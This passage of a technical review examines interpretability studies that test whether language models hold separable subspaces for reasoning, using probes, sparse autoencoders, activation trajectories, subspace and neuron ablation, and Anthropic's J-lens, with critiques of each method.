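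The capacity for an operation's result peaked just before the model wrote the result, dropped almost to baseline, and rose again, less steeply, when a later operation required it. Probes remained more than 90% accurate during the next two operations, so the information was still recoverable, but it was no longer arranged so that a simple readout could separate it easily.

The second rise might only reflect the model preparing to write the earlier result again. To check, Chun and colleagues told the model to print asterisks instead of its working, so it never restated the inputs to an operation. The capacity for those inputs still rose. The pattern also appeared when the model had to extract ages, incomes and credit scores from a paragraph and decide whether an applicant qualified. It appeared in other open models too, although some were much less accurate at the tasks.

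Most important for the subspace hypothesis, the two directions that separated an operation's inputs stayed much the same from one operation to the next, but the direction for its result differed between operations and changed again when the model recalled the result. A fixed subspace might therefore capture the inputs to the current step and miss its output. Chun and colleagues estimate that a step needs at least three dimensions. They measured a participation ratio of around 10 for the activity as a whole, but used 256 solutions with nearly the same layout, which would keep the ratio low whatever the model was computing.

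### Reasoning or its wording?

A subspace that represents reasoning rather than wording should respond similarly to the same inference in English, Chinese, code and formal notation. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, looked for such a subspace in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 18 concepts, including modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q"), set intersection and mental rotation, they wrote three texts in each of six forms, 324 in total. Then they averaged each concept's activations over all its forms and kept the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most.

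In the full activations, the distance between two texts depended mostly on their form. Its correlation with whether they shared a form was 0.43 to 0.53, and its correlation with whether they shared a concept was 0.10 to 0.20. Within the ten dimensions, the correlation with concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the correlation with form fell to 0.12 or less. Subspaces fitted to some of the concepts also helped to distinguish concepts left out of the fit.

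Most of the reduction from thousands of dimensions follows from the choice of 18 concepts, because the variation between 18 averages spans at most 17 dimensions in any model. The first ten directions captured 85–87% of that variation, whereas ten out of 17 equally important directions would capture 59%, which indicates some compression.

It is also doubtful that the models were reasoning, because every text already contained its conclusion and left nothing to infer. The Python version of modus ponens even defines a function called "modus_ponens". The subspace may group texts by subject matter, which would be useful to know about but isn't a reasoning process.

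Yuan and Su also ran an intervention that they consider causal evidence. They patched the ten dimensions from one form of a concept into another form of the same concept, and 90–96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. But a patch that does nothing scores 100%, and replacing ten random directions scored about 99%, so high overlap is compatible with the dimensions having little effect on the output. Patching in the dimensions from a different concept would be stronger evidence if the answer changed to match that concept. Deleting the ten dimensions did change the output, but in every model it had less effect than deleting five dimensions that encoded form. The numbers also need checking, because none of the five overlap scores falls within the 95% confidence interval printed beside it.

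*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for wording much more thoroughly. The study used solutions that Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B wrote to mathematical problems. GPT-5 labelled passages with one of eight operations, such as breaking a goal into subgoals, recalling a formula, deduction or arithmetic. The researchers then tested whether probes could identify the operation from activations on passages held out of training. As with the 18 concepts, the number of labels limits the dimension, because the averages of eight classes differ along at most seven directions.

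The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passage of the right kind receives a higher score than a randomly chosen passage of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3-8B the probes reached 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier that used only the words in the passage and 0.718 for one that used only its position in the solution. On passages containing words typical of a different operation, the probes still scored 0.919. The same word also produced different activations in the middle layers depending on the operation around it. Blocking attention to the 30 tokens before a passage weakened the signal at the start of the passage.

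So the activations encode more than cue words, but they may encode no more than the meaning of the text, since GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading it. Its labels matched the majority of human annotators in only 64 of 84 cases. The probes worked almost as well on passages with factual or logical errors (0.955) as on sound passages from the same failed solutions (0.971). Such a probe could therefore help someone follow what kind of step a model is taking, but it would be little help in judging whether the step is right.

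Cue words are a much bigger problem for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of perhaps 16,000. Several groups have labelled features as "reasoning features" because they are more active on written reasoning than on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, the study selected the 100 features that best distinguished written reasoning from general web text.

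They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary web text. With the most effective of several insertion methods, 45–90% of the features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a lenient threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the share was still 23–66% in the main configurations.

They looked more closely at 248 of the features that did not respond. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. All 248 features failed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

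Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that the training objective favours such cues. The objective adds a penalty λ for each unit of an autoencoder's feature activity. In the simplest case, with perpendicular directions, this shrinks each component by λ/2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. Suppose a cue word is a vector of length 1 along one direction, while a reasoning process is a vector of the same length spread evenly over 100 directions, or 0.1 along each. With λ/2 = 0.2, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and every component of the reasoning becomes zero.

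That argument also means the negative result can't rule out a reasoning subspace, since reasoning could be spread over many features and no single one would reveal it. The second test is also very demanding, because a capable model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Its results would be easier to interpret alongside the pass rate for features whose meaning nobody disputes, such as one for French text. Still, a feature clearly can't be called a reasoning feature just because it is more active on reasoning text.

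### Reasoning as a path

Another group of studies looks at how activations move and not at where they are. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, had GPT-5 write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, each on 20 topics and in four languages. Language models read the arguments without generating anything. Zhou and colleagues averaged the final layer's activations over each step and compared the resulting paths by position, by velocity (the difference between one step's average and the next) and by curvature (how sharply the path turns). These are the average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B:

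| Arguments grouped by | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Same topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Same language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Same logic, steps in random order | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Position depends mostly on language, while velocity and curvature depend more on logic. Five other models, up to LLaMA3 8B, gave similar numbers. If this holds up, a monitor that uses only single activations could miss logical structure in the changes between them.

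But arguments with the same logic also have the same types of sentence, such as conditionals and conclusions, in the same order. Shuffling the steps destroys both the logic and this order, so the control cannot separate their effects. A better control would keep the sentence types but make an inference invalid, for example by changing "the lamp is old" to "the lamp is green". *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) objects that the arguments are idealised. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) objects that the method uses only the last layer and needs text already divided into steps.

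In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B write solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark in numbered steps. They used probes to predict the step number from the activation just before each "Step" marker. Accuracy exceeded 99% for step 1 at every layer. For step 5, it started between 58% and 77% and passed 90% only after layer 6. When the model chose its own layout, the same probes scored 83–93% at their best layers, compared with 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Activations therefore carry a fairly general record of progress through a solution, although that record could be just a count of steps.

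Predicting whether the answer will be right is harder. A classifier using activations and their last change reached an AUROC of 0.87 at the best layer late in the solution, but only about 0.63 at early steps. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, so length does not explain the late signal. Averaged over layers, the activation just before the answer scored 0.81 by itself and 0.83 with the last change included, so the change added little. The classifier also transferred poorly, scoring 0.73 on harder mathematics, 0.64 on general exam questions and 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model chose its own layout. The GSM8K result is the most worrying for monitoring, because the problems were of the same kind and only the presentation had changed.

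*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations move farther and turn less during correct reasoning than during incorrect reasoning. The researchers measured this in eight dimensions, a number they set themselves, and used correctness labels to help choose the dimensions. Their distance measure divides the path's net displacement by the number of tokens, so it partly reflects solution length, with longer solutions scoring lower for the same displacement. On DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the method reached an AUROC of 0.806 on GSM8K and 0.749 on the MATH benchmark, barely above an ordinary linear probe (0.800 and 0.747). Its advantage was larger on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it reached 0.830 against the probe's 0.759.

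### Readable does not mean used or separate

Successful decoding on new text, with good controls, shows that information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it. In the earlier example of an activation (x, 0) whose output depends only on the second number, a probe reads x perfectly although x has no effect on the output. The same caution applies to probes that read whether an argument is logically valid.

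A perfect probe also doesn't show that the model stores the information separately. Let r be the result of some reasoning and f a recalled fact, each either 0 or 1. Suppose the activation is (3r + f, f). A probe along (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 3r, so it reads r without error. Suppose later layers take r to be 1 when the first number is above 2, and f to be 1 when the second is above 0.5. Both rules give the right answer for all four combinations of r and f.

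Now ablate the probe's direction, setting it to its average. The activation becomes (1.5r + f + 0.75, 1.5r + f − 0.75):

| r | f | First number | r as read | Second number | f as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

Deleting the direction of a perfect reasoning probe left the reasoning result right every time but reduced recall to chance, or right half the time. If the activation had been (3r, f), a probe for r would have been just as accurate, but deleting its direction would have removed r and left f unchanged.

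## Keeping or deleting a subspace and seeing what fails

A probe can read a direction perfectly even if the model doesn't use it, so we have to change the activations to find out what reasoning depends on. In the most direct test of this kind, Kean and Boix-Adsera searched two models for the smallest subspace that is enough for judging simple arguments, then deleted it to see which abilities failed.

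### Searching for the smallest subspace

Their method looks for what they call a minimal viable subspace, the subspace of lowest rank that still supports a task under retention. The neutral text behind the average activation appears in none of the tasks. At one layer and one rank k, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with a matrix of k columns and convert them into k perpendicular directions of length one.
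2. Run the model on 16 prompts, once unchanged and once retaining only those directions at every token position.
3. Compare the probabilities that the two runs give for the first token of the answer.
4. Adjust the matrix so that the two sets of probabilities move closer together, and repeat 1,600 times.

Kean and Boix-Adsera repeated this for several ranks at 15 depths in each model. They measured the gap between the two runs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

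KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, and q(t) is its probability under retention. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions match. If the intact model puts all its probability on "1" but retention splits it evenly between "1" and "2", the divergence is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. A search that stops near 0.69 in this example has therefore found a subspace that isn't enough to reproduce the intact model's answer reliably.

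The search doesn't need correct answers because its target is the intact model's own output, including mistakes. It also uses no information about premises or validity, so it will accept any subspace from which later layers can produce the same answer.

A search can miss a smaller solution, so the rank it finds is only an upper bound. This was a problem in Qwen3-8B, where from layer 6 onward one of the 4,096 numbers in an activation accounts for 99.98% of the variance, much of it at the first token of the text. The participation ratio would therefore be almost exactly 1, whatever the model was doing. Between layers 6 and 14, the search stalled at a divergence near ln 2 at every rank. Forcing the subspace to include two very large coordinates reduced the divergence at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.0034 without raising the total rank. The ranks reported for early layers may therefore reflect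 the limits of the search as much as the structure of the model.

### The arguments

Each prompt gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and tells the model to answer 1 if the conclusion necessarily follows and 2 if it doesn't. In one example the fact is "The desk is pink", the rule is "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", and the conclusion is that the desk is cool. The right answer is 2, because a desk could be pink without being cool. All the arguments have one of four forms:

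| Form, for the rule "if A then B" | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | A | B | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | not A | not B | No |
| Affirming the consequent | B | A | No |
| Modus tollens | not B | not A | Yes |

Each form also has a version with a negated rule, "if A then not B". Combining these with 48 sets of content, 14 wordings, and both ordinary and invented words gave 10,720 arguments, half of them valid.

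Kean and Boix-Adsera fitted the subspace to arguments that used ordinary words and 11 of the 14 wordings. They tested it on three sets of 256 arguments: one with new content, one with the three remaining wordings, and one with pronounceable nonwords. The unseen wordings included statements about sets, such as that all trains form a subset of all bolts. Unseen wordings are a much harder test than new names in an old template, but every argument still came with the same instruction.

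### One or two dimensions

Preserving the models' judgements took fewer dimensions at deeper layers. Two were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three test sets was 0.97 to 0.99 with the models intact. Keeping only the subspace left accuracy at 0.96 to 0.99, and ablating the subspace reduced it to chance (0.50 or 0.51).

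The control tasks showed the opposite pattern. They included recalling which of two words had appeared in a list, answering MMLU exam questions, naming the ink colour of a colour word, and multiplying one-digit numbers. Ablation left performance on these tasks largely unchanged, while retention reduced it to chance or below. Scores could fall below chance because answers such as "the" counted as wrong. Ablation also barely changed the model's probabilities when it continued a Wikipedia passage, whereas retention changed them greatly.

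Keeping only the subspace in Qwen means deleting the other 4,094 dimensions. Together, keeping and deleting the subspace give a lopsided double dissociation, so the results can't be explained simply by logic being more fragile than memory or factual knowledge.

But Kean and Boix-Adsera found these dimensions by searching for ones that preserve logic, and they did not run the same search for word recall or exam questions. Nearly all the control tasks require choosing between two labels. If each of them also has its own subspace of rank one or two at some late layer, the low rank is a property of two-way choices rather than of logic. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest mapping other tasks with their method in future work, which would be the most useful first step.

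Some of the controls are also weaker than they look. Qwen scores only 0.54 on the matrix puzzles before any intervention, so the puzzles can't show whether ablation leaves abstract reasoning intact. The MMLU score averages 59 sources, and only three test logic, so accuracy on those three could collapse without changing the average much. A model can memorise one-digit products such as 4 × 9. Two-digit products would be a better test of arithmetic, but Qwen gets only half of them right before ablation.

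### The inference or its verdict?

These arguments are valid when the fact affirms A or denies B, and invalid when it denies A or affirms B. Validity therefore has the same structure as XOR, and determining it requires knowing both whether the fact concerns A or B and whether the fact affirms or denies it. As in the XOR network, a single direction at a late layer may carry only the final result.

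Kean and Boix-Adsera trained probes to read both properties and validity itself. The probes reached near-perfect accuracy by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma. Qwen's two-dimensional subspace seems to hold a verdict on validity. It is at layer 22, just after the probes reach that accuracy, and a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments in a plot of its two dimensions. The evidence for Gemma is less clear, because its subspace comes three layers before the probes reach near-perfect accuracy, and a two-dimensional version of it shows clusters for the different argument forms. Some of the inference may still be unfinished at that layer.

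The low rank doesn't rule this out, because the subspace is retained at every token position. For a 60-token prompt, a rank-one subspace still keeps 60 numbers, one per token, and later attention heads can combine them. Retaining the subspace only at the last position would show whether the result is already present there.

Kean and Boix-Adsera found that, at the last layer they tested, the logic subspace in Qwen had become an output channel for "1" and "2". Ablating it reduced accuracy to 0% on exam questions labelled 1 and 2, but did not affect accuracy on the same questions labelled A and B. In Gemma, accuracy fell for every format, and the difference between formats was smaller. At layer 22 in Qwen, ablation left accuracy on the exam questions labelled 1 and 2 intact, so the subspace at that layer represents more than the choice between two digits.

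It could still be the verdict "valid" or "invalid", which later layers translate into a digit. It could also be a digit that the model prepares only for this type of question, since 1 meant "valid" in every prompt. Reversing the labels for the syllogisms would distinguish these possibilities, but Kean and Boix-Adsera changed the labels only for the exam questions.

Studies of attention heads suggest that much of the computation happens before any late subspace forms. *A Implies B* (2024) identifies some heads that locate the rule relevant to a question and others that process the stated facts. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) describes a sequence of steps for arguments of the form "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C". Early layers favour the wrong ending, B, because it followed A in the first premise. Later heads detect that B occurs twice and suppress it, and other heads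 move information about C to the last position. *Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026) studies a different task, inferring a concept from examples, and likewise reports that heads in early to middle layers build a subspace that later layers use for the prediction.

Some evidence also suggests that a late-layer "validity" direction is not specific to logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families using 1,280 syllogisms. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation before the answer "invalid" from the average before "valid". Adding or subtracting the resulting vector flipped nearly all judgements at late layers and almost none at early ones.

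Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a similar vector for whether the model judges a plain statement to be true, and this vector could also change judgements of validity. Its average cosine similarity with the validity vector was 0.53 to 0.64 in the two models they examined most closely. For a control vector representing category relations, the similarity was only 0.10 to 0.13. Because they grouped the activations by the model's own answers, their validity vector necessarily reflects the model's verdict.

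If the logic subspace lies close to the truth direction, deleting the subspace should also weaken the model's judgements of whether a statement is true. At a cosine of 0.6, deletion would remove 0.6², or 36%, of the variance along the truth direction. Kean and Boix-Adsera's exam questions don't test this, because they ask the model to choose between two answers rather than judge one statement. True-or-false questions would be an easy control to add.

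A fall to chance also doesn't prove that ablation erased the verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied subspaces that encode which language a text is in. In three of four models, deleting ten dimensions cut an existing classifier's accuracy to between 24% and 36%, but a linear classifier could still recover the language afterwards. Training a new probe for validity on the ablated activations would show whether the models keep a second copy of the verdict that later layers don't use.

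### Longer deductions

The result from PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction, fits worst with a general core for logic. Each prompt gives a shuffled list of rules about invented categories, such as "All blints are snicks", and the fact that Hannah is a blint. The model must then classify a statement that Hannah belongs to some category as true or false. True statements take one to three steps to derive. Some false statements come from reversing a rule, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

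Both keeping only the subspace and deleting it hurt performance on this test. If the subspace contained everything needed for logic, keeping it should have preserved these deductions. We would expect both failures if longer deductions need the subspace and a good deal outside it. Kean and Boix-Adsera plot the result separately and refer readers to their discussion section, but that section doesn't discuss it.

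The two models also differed in how far their scores could fall. Before any intervention, Gemma scored 0.989, but Qwen scored only 0.736, or 0.236 above chance. Qwen had scored 0.998 on an earlier version of the test, which Kean and Boix-Adsera replaced after discovering that a model could get every question right by checking whether the category appeared anywhere in the rules. That flaw shows how easily a deduction test can end up measuring word matching.

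All these results come from single answers without written reasoning, and written reasoning can change how a model judges arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, accepted only 61% of valid syllogisms with implausible conclusions when it answered at once, but 92.5% when it reasoned in writing first. A subspace that controls the immediate judgement might therefore have much less influence when the model can reason in writing.

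### Neurons for broad domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) deletes individual neurons instead of a subspace. It studies six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. These correspond to four networks in the human brain.

For every task they wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored each neuron in the feed-forward blocks:

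score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A neuron with activations of 2.0 and 0.5 on the two problems and a gradient of 0.2 scores 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on both problems or if changing it slightly doesn't affect the model's preference.

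Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of 2,000 neurons would therefore share about 457 neurons within a domain and about 117 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share about two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

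They then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model performed another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
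| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The rest of the pattern held in all six models.

Shared vocabulary explains only part of the grouping. When Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, agreement with the four domains was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sorting by prompt similarity reached at most 0.39. In GPT-2, an old and much smaller model that fails the reasoning tasks, the language tasks formed a separate group but the three kinds of reasoning did not.

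The size of the effect depends heavily on two choices. One is the replacement value. Han and colleagues took it from the alternative problem, which removes information and also pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When they used an average value instead, as Kean and Boix-Adsera do, the drop within formal reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points. The damage was still selective, since tasks in other domains lost only 0.6 points, but it was far from a collapse to chance.

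The other choice is how many neurons to replace. Replacing the top 5% in the same model lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it. The most specialised neurons are therefore few, and deleting enough neurons to severely impair one ability also considerably impairs others.

The averages are weaker evidence about logic, because 16 of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic or code. In three of the four logic tasks, the two versions have identical premises and differ only in whether the question asks which conclusion is right or which is wrong. A neuron that computes what follows from the premises would have the same activation in both versions and score zero. The selected neurons are more likely to respond to the switch between "right" and "wrong".

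### Separable subspaces without specialised neurons

Looking at individual neurons may also miss a clean separation. Saha and colleagues found separable subspaces in small recurrent networks whose neurons were not specialised. They measured the separation with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative.

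One of their experiments shows how much the choice of axes matters. They trained ten networks of 256 neurons to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. With subspaces of 50 dimensions each, they measured the following accuracies:

| Deleted | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
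| Everything outside both subspaces | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Saha and colleagues obtained this separation only with axes that need not be at right angles. Deleting groups of neurons, or subspaces at right angles to one another, gave an index near zero. Random axes with the same amount of distortion and axes fitted to shuffled labels also scored almost zero, so the method's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

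Kean and Boix-Adsera's method always deletes or keeps a subspace at right angles to the rest. If language models resemble these small networks, the method could fail to separate abilities that are separable. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

The motion and colour networks also needed more dimensions than a probe would suggest. Saha and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, but deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The separation between the motion and colour subspaces grew stronger until each had about 15 to 20 dimensions. The logic subspace's rank of one or two is much lower, which is easier to understand if that subspace holds a verdict.

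Saha and colleagues compared grammar with meaning in GPT-2 XL and two smaller language models. One subspace worked better for finding sentences with the same structure, and another worked better for finding paraphrases. They did not delete either subspace to see what abilities the models lost, and they did not test any reasoning task. The study therefore supports the general idea of separable subspaces, but does not yet support a subspace for reasoning.

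### Recall and reasoning

The hypothesis also predicts that deleting the parts of a model used for reasoning should leave its recall of facts intact. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions included puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which a solver infers the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

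Researchers looked for layers, attention heads and neurons that responded differently to recall and reasoning questions, then disabled them. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling an equal number of random components lowered each by 2%.

This is the double dissociation the prediction requires, but it is small. With 30 questions of each kind, a loss of 15 percentage points is four or five answers. A model can also answer some of the reasoning questions from memory. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in.

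Fartale and colleagues are also inconsistent about where reasoning happens. They write that recall dominates layers 0 to 6 and reasoning dominates layers 17 to 27, but in their list of layers with a stable preference, they assign layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning and layers 17, 19 and 25 to recall. In the abstract they extend the findings to the LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but in the methods they describe only the Qwen model, and in the conclusion they leave the other families for future work. The size of the selective damage is worth checking on a larger set of questions, but the layer assignments aren't reliable enough to guide a search.

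### Agreement, and a dispute over arithmetic

All four studies found that deleting a small part of a network can damage one ability much more than another. The three that measured damage to reasoning in language models found that some kind of reasoning can fail while other abilities survive. Factual knowledge survived in Kean and Boix-Adsera's study, and grammar survived in Han and colleagues' study. This is good evidence against the view that every ability depends equally on the whole network.

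The two studies disagree about how finely reasoning divides. Han and colleagues grouped logic, arithmetic and code in one domain because research links all three to the same human brain network. They then found that tasks in this domain share more of their most important neurons with each other than with tasks in other domains. But when Kean and Boix-Adsera deleted a subspace for logic, multiplication still worked. The choice of tasks may explain part of the conflict. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested one-digit products, which a model can memorise and recall with little calculation, and most of Han and colleagues' logic tasks measure something other than inference. The methods also differ, since one study compares neurons and the other deletes a subspace. Two tasks can share neurons that write to the residual stream in different directions, or share early steps but produce their answers separately.

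Saha and colleagues' results with recurrent networks suggest that overlapping tasks are hard to divide this way. Two unrelated tasks separated well, but when one task contained the other, or both used the same comparison, the best index they found with any setting was about 0.05. Multi-step deduction contains single-step inference, so these two may not be separable either, which would be consistent with the damage to PrOntoQA performance. Researchers could test this by running the search in the other direction. They would fit a subspace to long deductions or two-digit arithmetic in a model that can do them, delete it, and check whether the model can still solve single syllogisms.

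## Anthropic's J-space and silent reasoning

Kean and Boix-Adsera fitted their subspace to a single task, so they could find only directions that matter for that task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead gave every token in the vocabulary a direction, based on how strongly that direction makes the model say the token. They then tested whether the model also uses these directions to reason without writing anything down. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

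### A direction for every word

Anthropic's method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures the effects of small changes to a model's activations. Adding a small vector to the activation h at one layer and position changes the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. For a small enough vector, these changes are roughly proportional to it, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe them. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final activation per unit of change in the j-th number of h.

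A Jacobian computed from one prompt depends heavily on what that prompt asks. In a question about legs, for instance, strengthening the concept of a spider should make "8" more likely, while in most other texts it should make "spider" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which leaves mostly the effects that hold across contexts:

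J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t) over all prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J. To score the tokens, a model multiplies its final activation by a matrix W_U that has one row per token. The rows of the product W_U J are therefore directions at the earlier layer, again one per token. These are the J-lens vectors. Reading an activation takes one more step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

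Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top tokens in the resulting list are those that this activation makes the model most likely to output, now or later, on average across many contexts.

This small example leaves out the rescaling. Activations have two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and J has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The activation is h = (1, 1).

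| Token | Row of W_U | J-lens vector | Score without J | Score with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| ant | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| the | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 | −2 |

The scores without J are those of the logit lens, an older method that applies W_U directly to earlier layers. The logit lens cannot separate "spider" from "ant" here because it assumes a direction means the same thing at every layer.

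For one question, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the logit lens showed only meaningless fragments before layer 58. (Gurnee and colleagues give layer numbers as percentages of the model's depth.) The tuned lens, a third method, showed "red" from layer 38 onward and missed the step in between. Its training rewards predicting the model's output, so it tends to show the answer as early as possible.

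### Compact in use, but not low in rank

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the entire residual stream, just as the three vectors in the example span the plane. If they do, retaining their span leaves every activation unchanged and ablating it sets every activation to zero, so we learn nothing from either operation.

The J-space is small in a different sense, because only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define it as the set of activations that are sums of at most k of these vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. With k = 1, the J-space in the example consists of three rays from the origin, along (1, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). These rays don't form a subspace, because the sum of (1, 2) and (0, 1) is (1, 3), which lies on none of them, and neither does −(1, 2). With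 k = 25, each set of 25 tokens gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

Real activations lie mostly outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues split each activation into a remainder and a nearby point in the J-space, which an algorithm builds up one direction at a time. Different combinations of directions can give the same point. In the example, (0, 1) could be "ant" alone or equal parts of "spider" and "the", so a readout can name a concept close to the one the model is using.

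Anthropic counted the active vectors by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the fit less than a vector from a random set did. The median count was around 25 in the middle layers. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random vectors explained.

In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens vectors collapse into a small linear subspace, but the readouts there are mostly noise. In the middle layers, where the readouts make sense and the interventions work, the vectors spread over most of the available dimensions. No fixed matrix can isolate the J-space the way U could isolate the logic subspace at every token, because the active directions change from token to token. Monitoring the J-space therefore requires scoring the whole vocabulary each time, although this takes little computation.

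### Turning a spider into an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant".

Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". They first find the two weights c that bring the combination Vc as close as possible to the activation h. Then they exchange the weights:

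h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ(c) is c with its two entries swapped. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and h = (3.3, 0.4, 2). The weights are 3 and 0.5, since 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.3, 0.4, 0). Swapping the weights gives (2.3, 2.4, 0), so the new activation is (2.3, 2.4, 2). The third entry stays the same because both vectors are zero there. The weights must be fitted together because the two vectors are not orthogonal.

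After this swap at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 questions that require one unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Nobody had trained these directions to change the answers, so the result is more trustworthy than the one from the trained direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block, which Makelov and colleagues could reproduce with random weights.

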